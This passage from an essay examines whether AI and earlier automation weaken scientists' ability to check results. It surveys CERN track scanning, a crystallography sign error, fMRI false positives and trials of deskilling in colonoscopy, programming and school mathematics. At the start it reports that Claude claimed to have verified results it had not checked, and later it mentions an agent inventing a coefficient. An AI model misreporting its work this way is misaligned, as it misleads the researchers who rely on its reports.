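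It would be hard for AI systems to take the practitioners' place, even though they do the work and will discuss it for as long as anyone likes, because their accounts of what they did are unreliable. Claude, for example, told Schwartz that it had verified results it had not checked. A model can also be fluent while relying on bad sources. In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), experts marked short answers about gravitational waves out of ten. They gave mainstream answers between six and nine, and answers from a model based on fringe papers two or less. Someone who had learned the subject by talking to the fringe model might sound well informed and be wrong about nearly everything. The human experts could tell the difference, but it is unclear who will be able to after them.

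The premise that judging a result requires having done the work applies mostly to a field as a whole rather than to each individual. Somebody in the field has to do the work, or check it closely enough to know how it fails, and others can learn to judge from them. Nobody knows how many such people a field needs. Fifty were apparently enough for the American nuclear arsenal, although they worked full time on one problem and reviewed one another's designs.

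How much practice a person needs depends on what they have to judge. They need none to see that a laser doesn't work. Years of conversation may be enough to question an argument, as Collins questioned Barish's. Practice seems hardest to replace when a reading is steady, plausible and possibly wrong, and the checker has to decide whether to keep looking. Even then, someone with related skills may not need long to learn. The Glasgow physicists, who were experienced experimenters, needed about three weeks in the laboratory with the Russians, one in Moscow and two in Glasgow, but a weapons designer with a background in physics needed five to ten years. It's hard to say how long the astrophysics student would need, since she knows the physics but has never done an analysis of her own.

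A checker's practice does not have to be recent if they stay in touch with people still doing the work. Collins thought a short conversation could have brought him up to date on any technical point he had missed. But he had been confident about the moving air, and he found his mistake only because he was investigating why he had given the physicists such low marks.

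## What earlier automation did to scientists' skills

Scientists have handed work to machines many times, and some of the skills they gave up have almost disappeared. Particle physicists, protein crystallographers, brain researchers and synthetic biologists each automated tasks once done by hand or by judgement, with very different results. Nobody seems to have tested these scientists' skills before and after the change, so the evidence for lost skills is indirect. It comes from who stopped doing the work and which errors then went unnoticed.

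### Reading particle tracks

A bubble chamber is a tank of superheated liquid in which a charged particle leaves a trail of bubbles. Cameras photographed the trails, and physicists worked out from their shapes which particles had passed through. Powell reports in *The Analysis of Track Chamber Photographs Using Flying Spot Digitizers* that the three chambers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, were producing more than 300,000 photographs a week at the end of 1965. Laboratories trained large teams of people, known as scanners, to look through every photograph for interesting collisions and then measure the tracks in the ones worth keeping.

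In *Fortran, physics, and human nature*, Galison (1992) treats each solution to the problem of analyzing so many pictures as an argument about what it meant to be a physicist, and even a human being. Luis Alvarez at Berkeley relied on human scanners. In one of his laboratory's systems, an operator measured the tracks while a computer checked the results, so the operator could correct mistakes immediately. Lew Kowarski, who headed CERN's data-handling division, aimed for full automation.

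Brian Powell helped invent one of CERN's machines, which swept a tiny spot of light across each photograph about 1,500 times and sent the position of every dark point to a computer. The computer looked for expected patterns in expected places. With simple pictures from spark chambers, another kind of detector, the machine could both choose the interesting ones and measure them. Bubble-chamber pictures were too cluttered for this, so a person still had to find each collision and mark three rough points along each track before the computer could take over.

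Powell acknowledged the machine's main weakness: "If something unexpected occurs, the computer is no help." For example, if a reference mark lay just outside the region the program searched, the program recorded that it had found nothing.

CERN compared the machine with people on several thousand spark-chamber pictures. They agreed about 92 percent of the time on which pictures to keep, and differed mainly over things like very faint sparks. Powell worried more about occasional large errors that might lead physicists to misinterpret a collision, so CERN measured 691 bubble-chamber events both ways. Of the 23 cases where the results conflicted, the machine had caused a false interpretation in 11 and the human operator in seven, while five remained unexplained. The difference between 11 and seven is too small to show which was more reliable.

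*Old data, new insights*, an article from the British research council STFC, reports that computers had taken over from many of the scanning teams by the late 1970s. The skill of picking out a rare collision by eye declined along with the teams, but there is no sign that a run of wrong results followed. One reason is that physicists had already delegated much of the scanning to technicians, so they lost little practice themselves.

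Human scanning was also flawed. *Marietta Blau's Work After World War II* includes a colleague's recollection that Blau, who ran a laboratory for particle tracks in photographic emulsion, wanted automation partly to remove the scanners' biases. It also mentions her fear that the data would overwhelm the scanners. People miss the unexpected too. In the 1970s, photographs from CERN's Gargamelle chamber contained evidence of neutral currents, a way for neutrinos to interact that physicists had not yet confirmed. As Galison (1983) describes, physicists at first misclassified such pictures as ordinary neutron collisions. They could correct the mistake because they still had the film.

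Some physicists did object to losing touch with their experiments. *What can particle physicists count on?* (Galison, 1999), an outline of the book *Image and Logic*, describes a group who rejected Alvarez's factory-style chamber. They wanted to build, run and analyse their own experiments because they thought they could trust the results only if they had this control. Their view is close to the practice premise, and they acted on it by working with other detectors.

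The old skills may still be needed. Andrew Chisholm's group at the University of Birmingham is digitising tens of thousands of film frames from a CERN chamber that ran from 1965 to 1976, and investigating whether physicists could use them for research again (*Data Preservation in High Energy Physics*, 2026). *Four Decades of Computing in Subnuclear Physics* (2013) reports that physicists in several collaborations, when asked about reusing old data, agreed that any meaningful reanalysis would need members of the original team. Few of those people can still help with film that is fifty or sixty years old, so the Birmingham project may show whether reanalysis is possible without them.

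### A reversed sign in protein crystallography

Protein crystallographers use X-rays to find out how the atoms in a protein are arranged. Some of their methods depend on pairs of reflections that differ in strength only because of how certain atoms absorb X-rays. The sign of the difference helps to distinguish the true structure from its mirror image. If a program swaps the two columns of measurements, it reverses every sign, and the resulting map of the protein is a mirror image.

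Between 2001 and 2005, Geoffrey Chang's laboratory at the Scripps Research Institute in California published structures of two bacterial transporters, proteins of a kind that helps cells resist drugs. Gawrylewski reports in *Retractions unsettle structural bio* that the group had to retract five papers, which other scientists had cited 729 times, because of an error that Chang traced to about ten lines of code in a home-made program. Chang had considered the program's output as trustworthy as a social security number and said, "I didn't question it then."

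The program had automated a routine data conversion. Chang didn't check the conversion because he saw no reason to, and nothing suggests that he had lost the ability. The case is therefore a better example of automation bias than of deskilling.

It also shows how long an error can last among people competent to doubt it. Christopher Higgins, who studied the same family of proteins in London, said that his group looked at the first structure and "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why." Biochemical evidence pointed to a different arrangement, but nobody had another structure to compare it with. In September 2006 Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher published one for a related protein, and Chang found his error. Until then, the mistake had harmed some scientists who were right. *Sign Error => Five Papers Retracted* (2007) quotes the biochemist Gregory Petsko, who knew of scientists who could not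 publish results that seemed to contradict the structures, and of one whose grant application failed for the same reason.

Crystallographers have since made structures easier to check. Since 2008 the Worldwide Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures, has required authors to deposit their diffraction data along with a structure. It also asked specialists to agree on standard tests and now issues a validation report that compares each structure with its data and with the known geometry of molecules. The Chang case was one of several embarrassments behind these reforms. The report lets a referee use the specialists' knowledge without having all of it, but the referee must still judge what a poor score means, because even a correct structure can fit its data badly if the crystal was poor.

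### Default settings in brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen to find which parts of the brain are active during a task. The software divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and tests each one for activity. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, a typical experiment may involve more than 100,000 tests, so up to 100 voxels could appear active by chance even at a strict threshold of p < 0.001.

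Researchers rely on software to correct for this. In a common method called cluster inference, the program keeps every voxel that passes a chosen threshold, then calculates whether a group of neighbouring voxels is larger than noise is likely to produce. If the calculation is right and there is no real effect, only 5 percent of analyses should report any cluster.

Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested this in *Cluster failure* (2016). They took scans of resting people, treated them as if the people had been doing a task, and ran 3 million group analyses on random selections of the scans. Almost anything the software found was therefore false. With a loose threshold of p = 0.01, the three most popular packages (SPM, FSL and AFNI) could find a cluster in half the analyses or more, and the worst rate was 70 percent. The rate was much lower with a threshold of p = 0.001, but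 still usually above 5 percent.

The formulas assumed that the similarity between voxels falls off with distance along a bell curve, and that scans are equally smooth throughout the brain. In real scans, distant voxels resemble each other more than the bell curve allows, and smoothness varies from place to place. Noise therefore produces bigger clusters than the formulas predict.

The fMRI programs mostly worked as their designers intended, but their assumptions did not fit the data. Headlines collected in *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (Neuroskeptic, 2016) nonetheless blamed a software bug for undermining 15 years of research. The 70 percent figure is the chance that an analysis of pure noise produces at least one false cluster, so it doesn't mean that 70 percent of published findings are false.

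The scientists had encouraged the alarm themselves by writing that their results cast doubt on some 40,000 studies. Nichols soon regretted that number, and in *Errata for Cluster failure* (NISOx blog, 2016) he estimated that about 3,500 papers had used the worst setting. He also described how the journal at first refused a correction because it concerned interpretation, not fact. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) later put the number at 2,500 out of 23,000. Nichols also estimated that about 13,000 papers had made no correction for multiple tests at all, which was not the fault of any software.

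Karl Friston, who created SPM, and his colleague Guillaume Flandin defended the method in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* (2017). They argued that the theory holds only for strict thresholds and that the failure at loose ones was already well known. They also objected that everyone in the test had the same pretend task, so a real pattern shared by the resting brains could look like a false positive. Eklund and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different random timing for each person, and the error rates did not fall. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) pointed out in a commentary that the rates also depend heavily on the resolution to which the software resamples the scans, and that the original test had used the default resolution.

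If Flandin and Friston are right that specialists already knew about the problem, that reflects worse on the users. Nichols published a breakdown of the thresholds in 480 studies from 2010 and 2011. Of the 68 studies that used FSL, 53 (78 percent) had a threshold of 0.01 or looser, compared with only 28 of the 298 that used SPM (9 percent). FSL's default was 0.01, while 0.001 was the standard choice in SPM. Laboratories may differ in other ways, but many researchers seem to have accepted whatever threshold their software offered.

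Most of these researchers probably never learned the skills (never-skilling), rather than learning and then losing them (deskilling). According to Scientific American's *After Another Statistical Speed Bump*, the number of papers a year that mentioned fMRI grew from under 200 in 1995 to over 6,700 in 2015, so most users must have started after the packages existed. Flandin and Friston themselves recommend retesting the methods as researchers who don't know the foundations enter the field.

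All three packages now support permutation tests, which repeatedly shuffle the data to see how large a cluster chance can produce. These tests don't rely on either of the faulty assumptions, but in some analyses of a single group they also gave too many false positives. Eklund and colleagues traced this partly to signals from a large vein and found that cleaning the data more thoroughly fixed it. Most of the older studies cannot be reanalyzed, because few laboratories archived and shared their data.

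### New chores in biology laboratories

Barbara Ribeiro and colleagues studied synthetic biologists, who redesign living things, and found that their mundane work had multiplied and changed with the use of laboratory robots and data tools. These were supposed to free biologists from repetitive tasks such as pipetting. But someone has to prepare and supervise the robots, and someone has to check and standardise the data, according to a summary of the findings by Flanagan, Ribeiro and Ferri in an essay for the OECD. Biologists and computer scientists also spend time explaining their work to each other. Automated systems create more of all this work because they let a laboratory test more hypotheses.

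Flanagan and colleagues call this a digitalisation paradox. Bench skills probably decline in such laboratories, and the essay warns that young scientists may become unable to run an experiment without the machines or to fully understand what the algorithms produce. This is a prediction, because the summary of the study reports no test of skill and no wrong results. The summary does describe synthetic biologists slowly getting better at fixing machines and at dealing with the suppliers' technicians.

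These findings count against a simple version of the displacement premise, because automation changed junior scientists' work instead of taking it away. Some of the new work prepares them well for validation. Someone who has spent two years cleaning a robot's data knows many of the ways it goes wrong, though she may learn little about whether the experiment was well designed. But early-career researchers do most of these chores, get little credit for them when applying for jobs or promotion, and take much of the blame when a machine fails.

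### The calculator objection

Scientists regularly lose skills, and often nobody misses them. Nineteenth-century chemists identified substances partly by watching for a colour change or recognising a smell. *Experience generalized* describes how automated analysers replaced almost all of these tests during the twentieth century, serving the same purpose without the chemist's eyes and nose. Few people can now use a slide rule or a table of logarithms, and science is no worse for it. On this view, people who worry about AI are repeating an old complaint about calculators.

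The objection refutes any version of the practice premise that requires scientists to be able to do everything their tools do. But it relies on calculators and chemical analysers, examples that come to mind because they worked. Most users of the fMRI packages could not have done the calculations by hand either, and for years they did not know that the error rates were wrong.

Computers have made mistakes even in ordinary arithmetic. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium chip got some divisions slightly wrong, after a new Pentium computer gave different results from his older machines. Skill at long division would hardly have helped him, because he was doing far too many calculations to check by hand. He needed a second computer with a different chip, and the persistence to track down a tiny discrepancy.

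### Why some losses did no harm

The skills that scientists lost without harm were mostly ones nobody needed for checking results. Someone who has forgotten long division can still check an answer by multiplying, and a chemist who can't recognise a substance by smell can test the analyser on a known sample. The fMRI packages, by contrast, let people use them without learning when the results were valid, which they would need to know to check those results.

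It also helps if a tool has known limits, but its users have to know them. Powell could say in advance what his program would miss because he and his colleagues had specified what it looked for. Specialists also understood the limits of cluster inference, yet researchers ignored them in thousands of papers. A warning in the software, or a stricter default, would probably have prevented more errors than another technical paper.

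Independent tests exposed the errors in crystallography after five years and those in brain imaging after more than a decade. CERN compared its machine with people early, while it still employed operators who could measure by hand. The crystallographers had to wait until another group solved the structure of a similar protein. Scientists must also be willing to believe a test that contradicts an established result, and Petsko's colleagues found that journals and funders were not. Particle physicists now plan for disagreement. Flanagan and colleagues note that separate international teams at CERN's Large Hadron Collider run detectors that work on different principles.

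A few specialists can protect a large field if they have access to the tool. Three people wrote the paper that exposed the fMRI problem, and one of them, Nichols, had compared such methods for nearly his whole career. They could run all three packages, and other researchers had made hundreds of brain scans freely available. Chang's program was in-house software, so outsiders had little chance to find the ten bad lines.

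Finally, an error does less lasting damage if scientists keep the original data. Physicists could look at the Gargamelle film again, whereas most fMRI researchers can't find out which of their old results would survive a better test.

### Where general-purpose AI differs

General-purpose AI does not have known limits of the kind Powell could list. Nobody specified in advance which mistakes Claude would make in Nguyen's galaxy software. A developer can also replace a model with one that fails differently. AI is clearly better than the machines of 1966 in that it can often handle situations its designers did not anticipate, but this makes it harder for users to predict which ones it will get wrong.

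Whether an independent test exists depends on the field. Mathematicians can use proof assistants, but the main test of many interpretations, including those of the A-Lab's diffraction patterns, is still another expert's analysis. AI could make second analyses take much less work, so a laboratory could repeat analyses it now accepts on trust. But a second model may miss the same errors as the first, as GPT and Gemini did in Schwartz's project.

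AI meets the condition about specialists only in part. The companies that build the models employ people who study them, but few of those people will know which oxide potassium permanganate forms above 800 °C, as the A-Lab's critics did. Scientists who do know such things usually can't examine how a model was trained. Eklund and colleagues could trace the false clusters to two assumptions in a formula, but no such formula explains why an agent invented a coefficient. Every science still has specialists who can examine AI's results, but if the displacement premise is true, fields will run short of them.

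Keeping the data should be easier with AI than it was with fMRI. An agent's software can easily save every command, intermediate file and discarded attempt, which would let a later expert reconstruct an analysis even if its supervisor understood it poorly. But laboratories have to decide to keep these logs, and someone has to be able to understand them.

AI agents differ most from earlier automation in how much of the work one tool can do. CERN's digitisers took over measurement and some of the scanning, but physicists still decided what the tracks meant. In synthetic biology, robots left people with a great deal of checking and data cleaning, which gave them new skills as the old ones declined. An AI agent can clean the data, choose the statistical test, run it and write up the result. Scientists who supervise one may therefore not get the kind of new work that made up for earlier losses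 of skill, except for physical tasks such as freeing a jammed robot.

None of the four fields gave up so many tasks at once, so their history can't show how well a science would cope if it did. It does suggest that timing matters. CERN could compare its machine with hand measurements on 691 events because it still had people who knew how to measure by hand.

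## Experiments on whether using AI weakens skill

To find out whether AI weakens a skill, researchers have to test people without the AI. Several groups have done this with doctors, programmers and students. If the displacement premise is right, people who have worked with AI should do worse on these tests than people who haven't, because the AI did work that would have taught them something or kept them in practice. So far, the evidence that beginners fail to acquire skills is stronger than the evidence that experienced people lose them.

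### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyze the video and draw a box around anything suspicious. A common measure of an endoscopist's skill is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

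Four Polish centres introduced such software at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the endoscopists still did many colonoscopies without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared these unaided colonoscopies with those from the three months before the software arrived. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 patients to 22.4 percent of 648. At the old rate, the endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each and averaged almost 28 years of experience, so this would be deskilling, not never-skilling.

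The study was observational, and all four centres got the software, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, an AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the endoscopists may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. Zhou notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) that the study did not report how long they spent inspecting the bowel, which would help to test this explanation.

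Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which has the opposite effect. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower in the second period. However, the two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that these centres may just have had an unusually good three months beforehand.

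With the AI switched on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients. This was lower than their unaided rate before the software was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant. The AI may have partly made up for a loss of skill that it had caused. But tired doctors, or patients with fewer adenomas, would also have lowered the rate both with and without AI.

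Even if the AI was responsible, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved around the screen less when the AI was on. An endoscopist used to waiting for the AI to draw a box might search less actively when it is off. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal, propose that endoscopists shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. The distinction matters because a reminder might fix a bad habit, but recovering a lost skill takes practice. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses.

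### A trial in Norway that found no lasting loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after a period of using AI. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Seven of the endoscopists were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, the researchers measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm the type of growth.

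| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, on days between AI days |
| Norway, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI was gone |
| Norway, inexperienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI was gone |

The AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. When they no longer had it, their performance returned to its original level, after adjustment for differences between patients such as age. Without that adjustment, they seemed to keep part of the gain, but their later patients were older and therefore more likely to have polyps. The experienced endoscopists' performance barely changed throughout.

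The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced group, the estimated change in the odds of finding a polyp ranged from a 24 percent fall to a 12 percent rise. That range excludes a lasting drop as large as the 31 percent in Poland, if polyps and adenomas are comparable, but allows a smaller one. The inexperienced endoscopists also had about 17 more months of practice between the first and last phases. They might have improved in that time without AI, so an unchanged score could hide some lost learning.

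The two studies reach different conclusions, but both could be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when they did their unaided colonoscopies, whereas the Norwegians no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. That would fit Osmani's idea of a change in habits.

A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) followed endoscopists at a centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. These endoscopists were also tested while AI was still in use, yet their unaided detection did not decline over three years. Those who were good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived kept improving. This study did not randomly assign endoscopists either, and three years of ordinary practice could have hidden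 a small loss. Still, the Polish result is the exception among these studies, and it has the most obvious alternative explanation.

Colonoscopy is also a mild test of the displacement premise, because the endoscopist still handles the camera and watches the whole video. An AI agent that writes and runs an analysis leaves a scientist much less to do. A closer comparison may be a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila, described in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* When a group of accountants lost an automated system (not AI) that they had relied on for more than a decade, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The study covers only one group, but it suggests that people can lose skills if a machine does the whole task for long enough.

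### Software engineers learning something new

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people who had not yet learned the skill being tested. They recruited 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant that could write both programs correctly. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

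The quiz tested the skills a person needs to supervise AI-written code: finding errors, reading code and understanding the concepts behind it. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the group without AI averaged 67 percent, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group was about two minutes faster, but that difference could easily be due to chance. According to Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, the engineers without AI ran into more errors and probably became better at debugging by fixing them, which is what the practice premise would predict.

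Results varied widely within the AI group, which the average does not show. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the participants by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took code from the AI, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
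| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Left all the coding to the AI | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on the AI to debug or verify their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

Engineers who asked the AI only about concepts did about as well as those without AI. Those who had the AI find their errors did worst and were slowest. But the groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach. Engineers who understood Trio quickly may have asked better questions, and those who were already confused may have had little choice but to ask the AI to fix their code. The table therefore can't show that a struggling engineer would learn more by copying the habits of a successful one.

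The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less from a task when AI does it, but points out that they may also do more tasks. Someone who learns 75 percent as much from each task would have to do a third more tasks to learn the same amount. The AI group in this trial was nowhere near fast enough for that, although Goedecke notes that many of its members spent their time retyping the AI's code by hand. He calculates that the other AI users were 25 percent faster. Modern agents save far more time than this, but they also let people finish tasks without reading the code, and people won't learn to debug that way however many tasks they do.

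The quiz came straight after the task, so it doesn't show what the engineers remembered a month later. They had also been told to work as fast as possible, which probably discouraged them from stopping to learn. Doctoral students under pressure to publish are in a similar position.

### School mathematics and fractions

*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a larger experiment in high-school mathematics classes. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 1,000 students to practice without AI, with an unrestricted chatbot that could supply answers, or with an AI tutor designed to guide them through a problem. During practice, the chatbot group scored 48 percent higher than the group without AI, and the tutor group scored 127 percent higher. When all the students then took an exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than the group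 that had practiced without it, while the tutor group scored about the same as that group.

A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought that both tools worked very well. The same problem arises with Karamanis's imaginary student Bob, whose work looks as good as Alice's as long as he has his agent. The experiment is better evidence than the table of engineers that how people use AI matters, because here the researchers decided who got which tool. The guided tutor avoided the harm, but students learned no more from it than from ordinary practice, despite their very high practice scores.

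Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found an effect on unaided performance after only 10 to 15 minutes. In their first experiment, 354 American adults worked through 15 fraction problems online. About half had a GPT-5 chatbot for the first 12 and could get the correct solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning. On the last three problems, the people who had used it solved 57 percent and skipped 20 percent, while those who had never had it solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

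Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in this experiment. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but some people who were bad at fractions could pass that test only by using the chatbot's answers, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. The second experiment, with 667 people, used a short test without AI to decide whom to exclude. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71 percent against 77), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had just lost the chatbot again did worse (76 percent against 89) and skipped more questions.

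These experiments don't show deskilling in the usual sense, because people don't forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes. The people without AI had just had more practice at increasingly difficult problems, and the others may have been less willing to make an effort after being given answers. Payment did not depend on correct answers, so participants lost no money by giving up. The result is still relevant to validation, because checking often depends on persistence. The Glasgow physicists who measured sapphire said that patience was the main thing they had learned from their Russian colleague.

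In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly used the chatbot to get answers, and they solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, almost the same as people without AI. People who had the chatbot but ignored it solved 89 percent, well above the group that never had it. An unused chatbot is very unlikely to have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated, even though the groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start. Those who asked for hints may also have differed from the others, so their result doesn't show that hints are harmless. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, has the same limitation. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for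 those who had not asked, but weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

The harm may outlast a single session. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed a lasting drop in performance.

### When people learn from AI

Other studies found that people were better at a task without AI after working with it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three Polish endoscopists trained with AI and three trained without it. Each then did 1,000 colonoscopies unaided. The AI-trained endoscopists found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients and the others in 30.3 percent. The AI-trained group also seemed to spend about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, although more than a third of the inspection times were missing. Frequent alerts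 during training may have taught them to look carefully.

With 6,000 patients, the difference in detection is very unlikely to come from chance variation among patients. But it could easily come from differences among the six endoscopists, since one gifted endoscopist can raise the average of a group of three. The study also used existing records, and the endoscopists were not randomly assigned to their training. Still, it shows that people can train with AI and become good at working without it.

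Tsipursky describes a much larger study of 5,172 customer support agents, whose AI assistant suggested replies during live conversations. With the assistant, agents solved 15 percent more problems per hour on average, and the newer and less skilled agents gained most. During outages, agents who had worked with it kept some of the improvement. Customer support is very different from research, and the outages were not a planned experiment, but the agents were doing their real jobs and had used the AI for much longer than 15 minutes.

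According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled experiments repeatedly find that AI can improve people's performance while they use it but leave their unaided ability unchanged or worse, although the outcome depends a lot on how the interaction is designed. Shen and Tamkin cite two studies in which office workers and consultants did better with AI but were no better afterwards without it. One, by Wiles and colleagues, compares AI to an "exoskeleton", which makes people stronger only while they wear it.

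Tsipursky offers a plausible explanation for the different results. A support agent reads a suggestion, adapts it, sees how the customer reacts and then handles the next case. A student who copies a solution skips the part of the exercise that would have taught her something. The endoscopy trainees fit this explanation because they still had to examine whatever the AI had marked. If the explanation is right, the displacement premise holds when AI takes over the part of a task that people learn from, but not when it shows them how to do that part better. The studies did not test this explanation directly, and they differ in many other ways. An AI agent that gives the astrophysics student a finished analysis is more like the chatbot that supplied answers, unless she then works through how the analysis was done.

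### Tests of catching errors

Most of these experiments measured whether people could do a task, whereas a validator has to notice when someone else has done a task badly. The debugging questions in Shen and Tamkin's quiz come closest to testing this, and they produced the largest gap. Colonoscopy also tests whether doctors notice things, but they are looking for polyps rather than mistakes in someone's reasoning.

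*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) measured error detection more directly. Over four weeks, participants judged whether items were true or false, first alone, then in conversation with an AI, and then alone again with new items. The AI helped while it was available. But the judgements participants made alone after the conversation got worse each week, and declined more steeply than those they made before it. If participants had forgotten how to spot falsehoods, both would be expected to decline at a similar rate. Perhaps they had begun to rely on the AI within a session, or were tired by the end of it.

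*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which proposes a way to test what people learn from checking with AI, says that several trials found worse performance straight after AI use but that these trials do not establish durable skill loss. It also cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues (2024) in which AI helped people while they used it and left them neither better nor worse afterwards.

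People can also miss errors without having lost any skill. Tsipursky describes an experiment with 758 knowledge workers in which those with AI were 19 percent less likely to solve a business problem that researchers had chosen because the AI would get it wrong. This is closer to automation bias, since nobody had tested whether the workers' own abilities had declined. A study that looks only at errors people miss while using AI can't distinguish automation bias from loss of skill.

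### What a better experiment would measure

None of the studies described here tested working scientists on research in their own field. Most of the randomised trials tested people within minutes or days, while a doctorate takes years. Companies have records of millions of people working with AI, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* argues that the records mostly show how people use the skills they have and give little evidence of whether they are acquiring new ones.

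*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) outlines a more useful experiment. Researchers would randomly choose which teams get AI first, then record how much each team relied on it and how much practice its members still got. They would plant errors in the work and count how many of them people caught without AI. Some teams, also chosen at random, would receive extra training to test whether it could replace the lost practice. Comparing performance before and after AI arrives is cheaper and easier, but it can't separate a loss of skill from tiredness, different cases or other changes over time, as the Polish study shows.

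In astrophysics, researchers might give agents to half of a large group of new doctoral students and, two years later, ask all of them to examine ten analyses by hand. Some of the analyses would contain mistakes like those Nguyen found in his agent's galaxy software. The students would need enough time to investigate, since a quick quiz would mostly test memory. Keeping the other half from using AI for two years would be difficult, and the agents would probably be obsolete by the end. Even in Shen and Tamkin's trial, which took each engineer little more than an hour, the assistant, GPT-4o, was already an old model when they published the results.

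## Graduate training and the incentives that shape it

Most scientists learn to do research during a doctorate, so if AI keeps people from acquiring skills, the damage should start with doctoral students. In the largest study of how these students use AI, *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) searched for AI-generated text in the dissertations of about 226,000 people who earned doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics at American universities between 2019 and May 2026. The sample includes nearly all such graduates, except for about 15 percent of the engineers.

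### AI writing in dissertations

Gross and colleagues found no AI writing before 2023. The share of abstracts with AI writing then rose from 1.7 percent in 2023 to 18.8 percent in 2025 and 29.4 percent in the first five months of 2026, according to *使用AI撰写论文的博士生不太可能留在学术界* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Nature*'s report on the study. The rate was highest in mathematics and computer science, at 36 percent. Students from non-English-speaking countries and at lower-ranked programmes used AI more often.

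The researchers used Pangram, a commercial program trained on examples to tell human writing from AI writing. They ran it on every abstract and on a random sample of complete dissertations, spread across fields and years. They found that AI writing in the abstract was a good sign of AI writing in the rest of the dissertation. Gross told *Nature* that Pangram classified 90 percent of the flagged abstracts as entirely AI-generated.

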